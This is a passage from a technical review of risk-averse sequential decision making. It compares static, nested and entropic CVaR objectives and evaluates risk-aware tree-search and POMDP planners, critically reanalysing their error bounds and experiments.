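With exact arithmetic, the computed risk can therefore be too low but never too high, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error for a cautious agent. The underestimate can also lead to a bad choice. In another problem that Hau and colleagues construct, again with α = 0.5 and the same conversion to costs, the algorithm computes a CVaR of 0 and selects a policy whose true CVaR is 100, although an action it never selects would give 50. Changing one of the payoffs can make the loss arbitrarily large.

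The formula remains correct for evaluating a policy that does not depend on the running level, and the threshold method does not have this flaw. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar recursion finds the best policy for VaR. With costs, the agent's choice and the choice of levels are both minimisations, so their order does not matter. But the flaw affects the 2021 tree search in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, which extended the decomposition of Chow and colleagues without a proof.

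Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the value computed for a policy whose actions depend on the risk level is correct exactly when every partial run can be assigned a level so that three conditions hold. The levels must give the worst runs their correct weights, average out correctly at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it really takes. In the problem where the algorithm chooses badly, its policy takes one action in a certain state at levels up to 0.5 and another at higher levels. The agent arrives with a level of 0.5 and takes the first action. All the runs through that state then belong to the worst half, so their correct weight requires a level of 1, but at that level the policy would take the other action. No assignment meets all three conditions, so the algorithm underestimates the risk.

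Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy of this kind cannot always be optimal for every initial α. In the same problem, starting from α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 leads to the same state with the same running level of 0.5, but each starting point requires a different action there. A deterministic rule based on state and level can choose the right action for only one of them. This removes one of the method's main attractions, and they recommend computing a policy for one chosen α at a time. They leave open whether, for a given α, every policy has a version based on risk levels that the calculation evaluates correctly.

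### Applying the measure at every step

Nested risk avoids reversals by changing the objective. The agent applies the risk measure at each step to the risk value of what follows:

V(s) = minₐ CVaR(c(s, a) + V(S′); α)

Here S′ is the random next state. Shapiro and Li credit a 2010 paper by Ruszczyński with extending this approach to Markov decision processes. Pariente and Indelman use the same form in their planners for hidden states.

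In the example, the agent values G at 3, the smaller of 5 and 3, and B at 10. The value at the start is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.6 = 8.83, which is not the average over any fixed share of runs. The agent plans to gamble and still chooses to gamble when it reaches G, so it is consistent. But its policy has a static CVaR of 9.83, and designers who chose α = 0.6 to control the worst 60% of runs would have preferred the other policy. Delage (2025) describes a similar trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*: static measures are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent, and nested measures avoid this inconsistency but can be hard to interpret.

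The nested value can also be higher than the static one. Suppose an agent loses 10 only if two independent faults occur one after the other, each with probability 0.3. The mean loss is 0.9, and the static CVaR at α = 0.6 is 0.09 × 10 / 0.6 = 1.5. The nested calculation gives 0.3 × 10 / 0.6 = 5 after the first fault, and 0.3 × 5 / 0.6 = 2.5 at the start.

Neither value bounds the other because static and nested CVaR limit the adversary's weights differently. Static CVaR limits the product of the weights along a run to 1/α, here 1.67, while nested CVaR applies that limit to each step separately. With two faults, the nested adversary can use a weight of 1.67 twice, making the loss 2.78 times as likely, while the static adversary can make it only 1.67 times as likely. In the earlier example, the static adversary cuts the probability of G to a third, then makes losing the gamble five times as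 likely, and therefore certain. The product of these weights is 1.67, which is within the static limit, but the factor of five exceeds the nested limit for a single step.

Over n random steps, nested CVaR at level α is never more than static CVaR at level αⁿ, because the nested adversary can make a run at most (1/α)ⁿ times as likely. With α = 0.6 and ten steps, αⁿ is about 0.006. A level that looks mild can therefore make an agent behave almost as if it were planning for the worst case, so designers cannot reuse an α they chose for whole runs.

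Nested risk does have the practical advantage that the agent needs no extra memory. Chávez and Li note that it is closely related to planning against an adversary who picks new transition probabilities for each state and action. Grand-Clément shows that in discounted problems of that kind, an optimal policy can depend on the current state alone, even if the adversary can change the probabilities over time.

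Time consistency alone is weak evidence that a policy is good. Shapiro and Li prove that if no other policy beats a given policy in every outcome, they can construct later risk measures that make the given policy time consistent. These measures depend on the policy they are meant to justify.

### Entropic risk and the effect of discounting

With entropic risk, the agent can have both a static objective and a consistent plan, because the average of exp(βY) splits over the next states:

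Ent(Y; β) = Ent(Ent(Y | S′; β); β)

In the example, B adds 0.5 · exp(10β) to the average under both plans, so it does not affect the comparison. Both at the start and in G, the agent gambles if β is below about 0.37 and pays 5 if β is higher. At β = 0.4, the values from the start are 8.58 for paying and 8.61 for gambling. In G, they are 5 for paying and 5.24 for gambling.

Santos and colleagues describe entropic risk as the only risk measure that decomposes in this way. Shapiro and Li state that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of costs, only the mean and the worst case decompose this way. The two statements are compatible because entropic risk is not coherent, and the mean and the worst case are its two limits. Even a plan chosen by its worst case can change when it is recomputed if there are ties. Evaluated from the start, both plans in the example have a worst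 case of 10, so an agent could choose the gamble. In G, however, the gamble's worst case is 9, so paying 5 is better.

Designers who prefer to specify a tail share can use entropic value at risk (EVaR), which combines α with entropic risk:

EVaR(Y; α) = min over β of { Ent(Y; β) + ln(1/α)/β }

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) recommends EVaR because it is coherent, approximates VaR and CVaR, and still lets the agent plan backwards. The agent must keep the β it found at the start, just as it must keep w in the threshold method.

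Discounting complicates matters. If later costs count for less by a factor γ per step, the definition of entropic risk gives Ent(γX; β) = γ · Ent(X; βγ). Moving one step into the future therefore multiplies β by γ. *RASR* (2022) derives the resulting recursion, which Santos and colleagues also use:

Vₕ(s) = minₐ Ent(c(s, a) + γVₕ₊₁(S′); βγʰ)

At step h, the agent uses βγʰ, so it becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.95, an agent that reaches G after one step has a β of 0.38 and pays 5. If it reaches G after two steps, its β is 0.361 and it gambles. It planned for this from the start, so the policy is consistent. But an online planner that treats each new situation as step 0 would reset β to 0.4 and pay 5 after two steps, even though its original plan was to gamble. To avoid this, it must keep count of the steps.

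*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies the alternative of applying entropic risk recursively with the same β at every step. An optimal policy then depends only on the current state, so the agent does not need to count steps. However, this policy minimises a nested risk rather than the entropic risk of the total discounted cost.

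## Tree search that keeps track of bad outcomes

The recursions for static, nested and entropic risk require the agent to compute a value for every state it might reach. When a problem is too large for that, many risk-aware planners use a modified Monte Carlo tree search.

### How the search works, and what a stored mean leaves out

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible futures from the current state, one simulated run at a time. Each run has four steps:

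1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner picks an action in each state that is already in the tree, and the model draws the next state at random.
2. Expansion: when the run reaches a state outside the tree, the planner adds it.
3. Rollout: from there the planner continues the run with a simple fixed policy.
4. Backup: the planner goes back along the path and updates the visit count and the average cost of every action it took.

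When time runs out, the agent takes the action at the root that looks best. The quality of the result depends mainly on the selection step, because it decides where the rollouts go. The usual rule, UCT, dates from 2006. With costs, it picks the action with the lowest value of

Q(s, a) − C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average cost of the runs that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the planner chose a there. The subtracted term is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions the planner has rarely tried, so an unlucky start does not permanently rule out an action.

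Santos and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues later found a flaw in the original convergence proof. The proof treats the sampled costs as independent, but they are dependent in a tree because the costs that follow an action change as the planner finds better actions further down. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for the larger bonus C · N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2), which several newer risk-aware searches have adopted.

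Suppose the delivery robot runs this search on its errand. After many rollouts, the entry for the short route contains only a mean of 13.6 minutes and a count. A route that always takes 13.6 minutes would have the same mean, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 13.6 minutes, compared with 46 for the short route. Applying a risk measure after the search cannot distinguish the two routes, because the planner has already discarded the individual travel times.

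Storing a little more than the mean helps only if the extra numbers describe the tail. Trinh and colleagues note that earlier distributional tree searches assumed the distribution had a particular shape, such as a normal or a mixture of normals. At α = 0.05, a normal distribution with the short route's mean and variance has a CVaR of about 50 minutes, while the route's true CVaR is 82 minutes.

Hayes, Reymond and colleagues argued in *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) that a user often lives with the outcome of a single run, like the customer with only one package. Their search therefore estimates a distribution over the utility of whole runs. The follow-up, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds a simpler search that counts both the costs so far and those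 still to come. Both searches maximise expected utility, whereas a planner that minimises CVaR has to keep the distribution of costs itself.

### A distribution for every action: CATSO and PATSO

Trinh and colleagues call their two algorithms Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism (CATSO) and Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism (PATSO). The algorithms differ in how they store the distribution of each action's costs.

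CATSO divides the range of costs into a grid and keeps a count for each grid point, starting at one. Each new sample adds one to the count at the nearest point. PATSO keeps the sampled costs themselves, called particles, and counts how often each has occurred. To save memory, PATSO can limit the number of particles by merging the two closest into their weighted average whenever the limit is exceeded. Merging preserves the mean but can lose detail in the tail.

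To select an action, the planner does not use the stored distribution directly. It draws random probabilities that are plausible given the counts, a technique called Thompson sampling, and computes the CVaR of the result. It then subtracts the exploration bonus and picks the action with the lowest score:

score(a) = CVaR(randomly drawn distribution for a; α) − C · N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2)

Suppose PATSO has simulated the short route 25 times and met the obstacle once. The stored distribution gives a CVaR of 46 minutes at α = 0.1. One draw might put the probability of a blockage at 0.02, which gives a CVaR of 28 minutes, and the next might put it at 0.08, which gives 82 minutes. Because of this variation, the planner returns to the route while its risk is still uncertain. The draws vary less as the counts grow.

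In the backup, each state passes a single number up the tree:

V(s) = Σₐ [ N(s, a) / N(s) ] · CVaR(stored distribution for a; α)

V(s) is the average CVaR of the actions tried in s, weighted by how often the planner tried them. The action that led to s then receives a new sample, its immediate cost plus γV(s). At first V(s) gives poor actions a lot of weight, but their share shrinks as the search concentrates on better ones. Keeping one number per state takes much less computation than combining whole distributions. It also makes the samples higher in the tree risk values rather than total costs, so the search estimates nested CVaR. When the search ends, the agent takes the root action whose stored distribution has the lowest CVaR, without a random draw or bonus.

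The two forms of storage treat unseen outcomes differently. If PATSO has never sampled the obstacle, its only particle for the short route is at 10 minutes, and every draw gives a CVaR of 10. CATSO's starting counts leave some probability on costs it has never sampled. This guards against surprises, but the effect can take many rollouts to fade. On a grid from 0 to 100 minutes in one-minute steps, a route that took 10 minutes in all of its 1,000 rollouts would still have a CVaR of 47 at α = 0.1, because the starting counts fill most of the worst tenth. In their experiments, Trinh and colleagues used a grid that starts with a tiny range and stretches to cover new samples, so it does not extend beyond the costs already sampled.

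### What the error bound covers

Trinh and colleagues prove that after n rollouts the expected error of the value at the root satisfies

E| Vₙ(s₀) − V*(s₀) | ≤ C′ / √n

where V*(s₀) is the true optimal nested CVaR and C′ is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rollouts. Ordinary tree search with the larger bonus has the same rate, so tracking the tail does not slow convergence except through the constant.

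The proof assumes a tree of fixed depth, bounded costs, finitely many possible next states for each action, and a single best action in every state. It also assumes that the error of the rollout estimates at the bottom of the tree shrinks at this rate. The proof covers CATSO with a grid fixed in advance and PATSO with no limit on particles, but the experiments used a stretching grid and a limited number of particles.

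Rounding samples to a fixed grid with spacing Δ moves each one by at most Δ/2. Because CVaR is monotone and translation invariant, rounding also changes CVaR by at most Δ/2 at each level of the tree. An error bound of order Δ/α is therefore loose, especially for small α.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the estimated value at the root, so it does not directly limit how bad the recommended action can be.

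### Five small tests

Trinh and colleagues compared their planners with three that store only single numbers: UCT; MaxUCT, which passes the best action's value up the tree instead of an average; and PowerUCT, which uses a power mean. They ran every planner with 50 random seeds and 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, then evaluated its recommendation in 200 further runs per seed. The table gives the average number of catastrophes in those 200 runs, along with the value gap, which is the difference between the true nested CVaR at the root and the planner's estimate.

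| Test | Catastrophes: three baselines | CATSO | PATSO | Value gap: three baselines | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | 120 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Risky Shortcut | 7.7–8.1 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Betting Game | 21–23 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Guarded Maze | 60–62 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

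The most dramatic result, in Risky Treasure, is the least persuasive. The safe branch earns 2. On the risky branch, the agent receives a noisy hint and can then quit, losing 1, or proceed, which earns 500 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 otherwise. The baselines failed in about 120 of 200 runs, as expected of an agent that always proceeds. By the stated odds, proceeding earns 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194 on average, so CATSO and PATSO avoided a loss of 10 by forgoing nearly all of the available gain.

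The planners turned down the prize because α was 0.25. The worst quarter of the risky runs are all failures, so the size of the prize doesn't affect the CVaR, and the planners would have turned down 500 million too. Proceeding has the better CVaR only when α is above about 0.61. An agent that can tolerate a loss of 10 should not plan this way.

Caution makes more sense in the Guarded Maze. A short path leads past a guard, where the agent can lose up to 60 units, while a longer path avoids the guard but loses one unit for each extra step. An episode has at most 20 steps, so the detour loses much less than the worst outcome. The baselines met a severe outcome in about 61 of 200 runs, CATSO in 1.3 and PATSO in none. In Risky Shortcut, wind can push the agent off a cliff with probability 0.02 in each windy cell. The baselines fell in about 4% of runs, roughly the rate expected on a path through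 two windy cells, and CATSO and PATSO never fell.

In the Autonomous Vehicle test, CATSO had by far the smallest value gap but as many catastrophes as the baselines. The average cost of its worst 5% of runs was 31.4, hardly better than the baselines' 31.7, while PATSO had a larger gap but a lower average cost of 28.2. In the Betting Game, PATSO had the smallest gap but went bankrupt four times as often as CATSO. The theorem covers only the value, and an accurate value at the root evidently does not guarantee a good choice of action.

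The vehicle test also has few catastrophes to avoid. A stretch of highway costs 1, 2 or 10 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, for an average of 4.8. A lane always costs 4, and a street costs 3.4 on average. Even a risk-neutral planner therefore has little reason to prefer the highway, which may be why the baselines had only about three catastrophes in 200 runs.

The design of the tests limits what these results can establish. The search minimises nested CVaR, but the evaluation uses static CVaR, so even a perfect search may not score best. Trinh and colleagues also tuned α for each test, choosing from four values between 0.05 and 0.25, whereas in practice α should express how much risk the designers accept. All three baselines are risk-neutral, so the tests show that planning with a tail-risk measure gives better tail outcomes than planning without one, but not whether CATSO or PATSO beats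 other risk-aware searches. Trinh and colleagues say that the baselines remain competitive on average return, but their full table of results omits the averages, so readers cannot see how much the added safety reduced average return.

### Rare events that the search never samples

The accuracy of a stored distribution depends on the samples in it. If a bad outcome has probability 0.02, then 20 independent rollouts all miss it with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. A planner needs 149 rollouts of the action for a 95% chance of sampling the outcome at least once, and about 3,000 if the probability is 0.001.

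The CVaR estimate can be much too high or much too low. Suppose an action costs 20 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.02 × 20 / 0.05 = 8. With 20 rollouts, the worst 5% is a single run, so the estimate is 0 if no run hits the bad outcome and 20 if any does. About two batches in three make the action look safe, and the rest greatly overstate its risk. The estimates average about 6.6, so they are also too low on average.

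Thousands of simulations are usually enough at the root, but samples are scarce deeper in the tree. With 50 branches at each step, there are 125,000 possible paths three steps ahead, so 10,000 simulations cannot cover them all. Nested CVaR makes the shortage worse because it needs a separate estimate of the tail at every state.

The search corrects some of these errors by itself. If an action looks safe by luck, the planner samples it more often and eventually finds the bad outcome, although an online planner may reach its deadline first. When early rollouts make an action look too dangerous, the planner may overestimate its risk for a long time, because it returns to that action mainly due to the exploration bonus.

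### Maximising reward under a limit on CVaR

An agent does not have to minimise CVaR. It can treat reward and harm as separate quantities, maximise the average reward and keep the tail of the harm below a limit. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* applies tree search to this problem:

maximise E[total reward] subject to CVaR(total cost; α) ≤ τ

The first of its two planners, CVaR-MCTS, turns the limit into a price. In each state it picks the action with the highest value of

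Q(s, a) + b₁x − λ · ( CVaR(s, a) + b₂x − B ), where x = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) )

Here Q is the average reward, CVaR(s, a) is the estimate from the rollouts so far, B is the remaining part of the limit, and λ is the weight on risk. After each rollout, the planner raises λ if the estimated CVaR exceeds B and lowers it otherwise. If λ settles at the right level, the planner accepts risk where it brings the most reward.

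The two bonuses have opposite effects. The term b₁x makes the planner more likely to try unfamiliar actions, while b₂x raises their estimated risk above what the samples show. With both constants set to √2, as in the proofs, the second effect is stronger once λ exceeds 1, and the planner avoids unfamiliar actions. That is prudent in a real vehicle, but a simulated crash is harmless, and avoiding unfamiliar actions in simulation makes it harder to learn which ones are actually risky.

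"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If the estimated CVaR is within the limit and every node has had enough visits, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, enough means

N ≥ 4 · ln(2/δ) / (α²ε²)

With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 148,000 visits to each node. An online planner could make that many visits only near the root, if at all, so the guarantee has little relevance to a typical search.

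The second planner, W-MCTS, adds a margin to the estimated CVaR to allow for scarce samples. It uses an ambiguity set of all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the sampled one. This distance is the least average amount by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the robot's short route, raising the chance of a blockage from 0.04 to 0.05 is a distance of 0.9 minutes. A distance of ε can raise the CVaR by at most ε/α. W-MCTS lets the distance shrink with the number of visits, so that the margin is

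ε₀ / ( α · √N(s) )

A 95% guarantee requires ε₀ to be about 1.36. At α = 0.1, the margin is then 1.36 after 100 visits, more than the range of a cost between 0 and 1, and still 0.14 after 10,000 visits. The margin also depends on visits to the state rather than the action, so it is the same for every action in that state and cannot change which one looks best at a given λ. As written, it can influence the search only through λ, although the actions with the fewest samples need the margin most.

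The experiments compare seven methods on four simulated driving tasks, with 30 runs each. On the highway task, W-MCTS had an average reward of 0.84 and a CVaR of 0.24 at α = 0.1. CVaR-MCTS had 0.76 and 0.30, and ordinary tree search had 0.41 and 0.70. The ranking was the same on the other three tasks.

These differences are large, but they do not show how well the planners trade reward against risk. In all 28 combinations of method and task, the average reward and average cost add up to between 0.97 and 1.01, so earning more reward was almost the same as incurring less cost. With so little conflict between the two, ordinary search, which has no limit to respect, should have done at least as well as the others. Its low reward suggests a poor search or poor settings rather than an effect of ignoring the tail.

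It is also unclear whether the planners met the limit of 4 over 20 steps. If the reported CVaRs are totals, every method, including ordinary search, stayed far below it. If they are averages per step, the limit is 0.2 and no method met it.

### Entropic risk and objectives that depend on the whole run

Entropic risk avoids much of the storage problem because the average of exp(βY) is an ordinary mean. If the planner fixes β in advance for each depth, it can compute the measure from one running average per action. The entropic search of Santos and colleagues keeps UCT's structure but replaces the mean cost with the entropic risk of the sampled costs and uses the larger exploration bonus.

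The exponential makes rare events harder to estimate, because a single very bad rollout can dominate the average. For one decision with costs between −R and R, Santos and colleagues bound the error after n rollouts by a multiple of exp(2βR)/√n. With R = 1, raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies this bound by 7.4, so keeping the same bound takes about 55 times as many rollouts.

In practice, the search works at values of β where the bound is useless. In one test, a simulated robot packs five grocery items into bags, a problem with about 20 billion possible states, and tries to use few bags without crushing or spilling anything. With 5,000 rollouts per decision and total costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the robot had 40 accidents in 500 episodes at β = 1 and 7 at β = 25. An adaptation of the earlier search by Hayes and colleagues, which has no guarantee, had 40 and 5 accidents at the same values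 of β. The difference between 7 and 5 is well within the margin of error, so this test showed no safety benefit from the guarantee. On two smaller problems, where an exact solution is available, the new search came close to it in 18 of 19 settings.

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) extends this search to goals that are not sums of step-by-step costs. In its opening example, a robot should divide its time as evenly as possible among three rooms. The value of another minute in a room depends on how long the robot has already spent in each room, so no fixed cost per step can express the goal. Entering the third room may also damage the robot beyond repair. A risk-averse robot alternates between the two safe rooms and always gets the same middling result, while one that optimizes only its average result may try the third.

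To plan for such a goal, the agent adds a running record of its visits to the state and assigns the whole cost at the end of the run. This turns the task back into an ordinary MDP, with a separate state for every possible history. There are far too many histories to solve it offline, so the agent searches only those that can follow from its current one. For discounted tasks that never end, the planner cuts the run off after H steps. This adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, where L measures how sharply the objective responds to changes in the visits.

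In the main tests, the agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid where it can get stuck on difficult terrain. When the goal was to visit all squares evenly, raising β from 0.001 to 1,000 lowered the worst cost in 128 runs from 0.93 to 0.48 but raised the average from 0.17 to 0.30. When the goal was to imitate another agent's visits, raising β from 0.02 to 500 lowered the worst cost from 0.81 to 0.44 but raised the average from 0.11 to 0.19. The most cautious imitating agent stayed off difficult terrain for the first 40 steps and crossed it later. Santos, Vital and colleagues attribute this to discounting, because getting stuck near the end adds less to the total cost.

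In a third test, the agent had to bring home two resources, the more valuable of which lay near enemies. At β = 0.125 the average cost was 0.16, but enemies defeated the agent in a small fraction of runs, at a cost of 1. At β = 8 enemies never defeated the agent, but in 82% of runs it came home with nothing or with only the less valuable resource, and the median cost rose to about 0.87.

The reported figures suggest that this result reflects a search failure as well as caution. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a policy with an average cost of 0.16 has an entropic risk of at most 0.77 at β = 8, while a policy with at least half its costs at 0.87 or more has an entropic risk of at least 0.78. If the planner applied β to costs on this scale, the bolder policy was therefore better even by the cautious agent's own measure, and the search at β = 8 failed to find it.

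## Planning when the state is hidden

When an agent cannot see its current state, each node of its search tree holds a belief about the state. The agent may already be in a bad state without knowing it, and it may later discover that its situation is worse than it thought. Planners for hidden states differ in which of these two risks they treat cautiously.

### Beliefs made of particles

An exact belief can spread over infinitely many states, so most online planners approximate it with particles. A particle is one possible state xᵢ with a weight wᵢ, and dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. During the search, the planners of Pariente and Indelman update a belief in three steps:

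1. Draw one particle at random, in proportion to the weights, and simulate the action from that state to get an observation z.
2. Move every particle through the transition model, which gives new states xᵢ′.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of z in the particle's new state: wᵢ′ = wᵢ · O(z | xᵢ′, a).

Suppose the office robot has 100 equally weighted particles, 20 with mail waiting and 80 without. A positive sensor report multiplies the weights of the first group by 0.92 and those of the second by 0.05. The totals become 18.4 and 4, so the belief in mail rises to 82%, as in the exact calculation. But a particle set can omit a rare state, and reweighting cannot restore it. If a hazard has probability 0.01, a set of 200 particles has a 13% chance of omitting it.

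Each observation in the search tree leads to a new belief, and a sensor with continuous readings, such as distances, almost never produces the same observation twice. Every simulation would then open a new branch, and the search would never return to a belief to improve its estimate. Progressive widening solves this by limiting an action with N visits to about k · Nᵖ branches, where k and p are constants and p is below 1. Once an action reaches its limit, further simulations follow existing branches. With k = 1 and p = 0.5, 100 visits produce about ten branches.

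Two established planners represent beliefs as sets of sampled states, called particles. PFT-DPW (particle filter tree with double progressive widening) carries a full set of particles along each simulated path. POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) simulates one state at a time and adds it to the beliefs it passes through, so beliefs that the search visits more often gain more particles. PFT-DPW needs more computation per simulation, but it lets designers supply their own method of updating beliefs.

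### Nested CVaR over future beliefs

In January 2026, Pariente and Indelman adapted both planners to nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR or ICVaR. They also adapted sparse sampling, a simpler method that is easier to analyse. All three use the recursion

Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ · CVaR(V(b′); α), where V(b) = minₐ Q(b, a)

Here c(b, a) is the average cost of action a over the states in belief b, and b′ is the next belief, which is random because it depends on the observation. The agent is risk-averse about what it may learn, but risk-neutral about whatever is still hidden when it incurs a cost.

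This makes the result depend on how the designers divide a task into steps. Suppose the delivery robot does not know whether an obstacle blocks the short route, and α = 0.1. If the model treats the whole trip as one action, it assigns that action the average time, 13.6 minutes. No later belief can raise that figure, so the robot takes the short route at every α. Now suppose the model splits the same trip into two steps: the robot commits to the route and sees whether an obstacle blocks it, then makes the drive, which takes 10 or 100 minutes. The CVaR now covers two possible beliefs and comes to 46 minutes, so the robot takes the detour.

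Sparse sampling tries every action in every belief it reaches. For each action, it draws n successor beliefs, computes their values recursively, and averages the worst ⌈αn⌉ values. With five actions and 20 successors per action, it evaluates a million beliefs three steps ahead. The method therefore suits only short horizons and small sets of actions.

### The error bound at small α

Pariente and Indelman prove how far the sampled value Q̂ can fall below the true value Q, which is the dangerous direction for a cautious agent. For a fixed policy and D steps of lookahead, with probability at least 1 − δ,

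Q − Q̂ ≤ γ · R · K · √( 5 · ln[ 3(nᴰ − 1) / (δ(n − 1)) ] / (αn) )

R is the range of the cost of one step. The factor K does not depend on n:

K = D + (D − 1)/α + (D − 2)/α² + … + 1/αᴰ⁻¹

The square root shrinks as n grows, so the estimate converges to the true value. But K contains powers of 1/α, with exponents up to the length of the horizon. At α = 0.1, K is 123 over three steps and about 1.2 billion over ten. If step costs lie between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, keeping the error below 1 over three steps with 95% confidence takes about 29 million successors for each belief. The bound for choosing the best action is larger because it has to hold for every action at once.

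Most of this growth comes from one step of the proof, which allows an error of ε in the successors' values to become ε/α in their CVaR. But if every value is within ε of its true value, the CVaR is too, as with the rounded samples in CATSO. With that correction, K falls to D(D + 1)/2, which is 6 over three steps and 55 over ten, and the number of successors falls from 29 million to about 46,000. That is still far more than an online planner can draw, but the guarantee need not worsen exponentially with the horizon.

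### A new exploration bonus and no rollouts

The exploration bonus in ordinary tree search rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average. The ICVaR planners replace it with a bonus shaped like the new bound:

C · √( ln[ (N(b)ᴰ − 1) / (δ(N(b) − 1)) ] / (α · N(b, a)) )

N(b) and N(b, a) count visits to the belief and to the action, and the constant C replaces the factors that do not depend on these counts. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 makes the bonus 3.2 times as large. In the experiments, C was ten times the cost range of one step, the horizon was ten steps and δ was 0.05. With these settings, after 1,000 visits to the root, an action with 100 visits has a bonus about 2.5 times the largest possible difference in total cost. A bonus this large makes the search spread its visits almost evenly across actions instead of concentrating on the better ones.

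The formula also counts each visit as a new sample of the successor beliefs, but with progressive widening, 100 visits may produce only ten branches, and the worst tenth of those is a single branch.

The ICVaR planners also extend the tree to the full planning depth in each simulation instead of using rollouts. A planner can add a rollout's result to a running average, but it cannot update a CVaR this way because it needs all the values under an action to know which belong to the tail. On the way back up the tree, the planner recomputes the CVaR of each action on the path over all of that action's branches. Nodes deep in the tree often have only one branch, so their CVaR is just the value of one sampled future.

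As printed, the ICVaR version of POMCPOW gives every branch the same weight, regardless of how often its observation occurred. This is reasonable for continuous sensors, where each branch is a separate sample. With only two observations, "clear" and "blocked", equal weighting would give the short route a time of 55 minutes at α = 1 instead of 13.6. Designers using such a sensor would have to weight the branches by frequency.

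### Results on LaserTag and LightDark

Pariente and Indelman compared the new planners with the originals on two standard problems. In LaserTag, an agent pursues an opponent through a grid with noisy range sensors. In LightDark, an agent must reach a goal, but the accuracy of its position readings depends on where it is. Each planner had 4 seconds per step and ran for 200 episodes, with α = 0.1. The scores are estimates of nested CVaR, so lower is better.

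| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| ICVaR-POMCPOW | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| ICVaR-PFT-DPW | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51%, well outside the margins of error, but the scores come from a coarse estimate that covers only three steps and draws five successors per step. With five samples, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is the worst of the five. For the short route, the worst of five trips averages 26.6 minutes, while the true CVaR is 46 minutes. The scores therefore give rare disasters too little weight. They show that the new planners are better at their own objective, but they don't measure how many accidents the planners avoid or how much the planners add to the average cost.

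### Earlier risk-averse planners for hidden states

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, presented online algorithms that maximise average reward while keeping the agent's future beliefs safe with at least a stated probability. Their safety condition can be a limit on CVaR. They described chance constraints as the usual choice in earlier online planning with constraints. Their work is an earlier example of online planning for risk-averse POMDPs than the paper by Pariente and Indelman, who write that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first.

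*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides a second example, a tree search that minimises the static CVaR of the total cost when the transition model is unknown. The unknown model is a form of hidden state. The agent searches again after every step. In one test, a car chooses among roads with unknown traffic conditions. If we define cost as 80 minus the reward, it equals the journey time when the car arrives. A risk-neutral search had an average cost of 29.8 and a CVaR of 74.4 at α = 0.03. The risk-averse search raised the average to 50.4 but lowered the CVaR to 56.5.

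The same paper shows why an agent should not replace an unknown model with its average. In its example, an agent with 10 units of money can bet on a game that it will probably win, but whose odds it does not know. A cautious planner that used the average odds lost everything in the worst 3% of runs, while the tree search almost never bet at that risk level. The probability of losing the first two bets is about 0.05 under the agent's prior, compared with 0.008 under the average odds, because one loss suggests that the game is unfavourable.

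The January planners do appear to be the first online planners for hidden states that minimise nested CVaR, which is a narrower claim.

### CVaR of each immediate cost

In September 2026, Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, moved the risk measure to the other term of the recursion:

Q(b, a) = CVaR(c(x, a); α) + γ · E[V(b′)], with x drawn from b

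The agent now assumes the worst about its present state and averages over what it may learn. Because the future enters as an ordinary average, designers can use any existing POMDP planner and change only the calculation of the immediate cost. The two versions of the robot's trip now give the opposite results:

| Value of the short route at α = 0.1 | Nested CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|
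| The robot incurs the cost before it knows about the obstacle | 13.6 | 46 |
| The robot sees the obstacle before it incurs the cost | 46 | 13.6 |

The new method also simplifies the error analysis. The planner computes the CVaR directly from the particles and only has to estimate an average by sampling, so the sampling error does not depend on α. Pariente and Indelman contrast this with the powers of 1/α in their January bound, but tightening the January proof removes most of that difference. A smaller α still requires more particles, roughly in proportion to 1/α², and the experiments used fewer than the theory requires.

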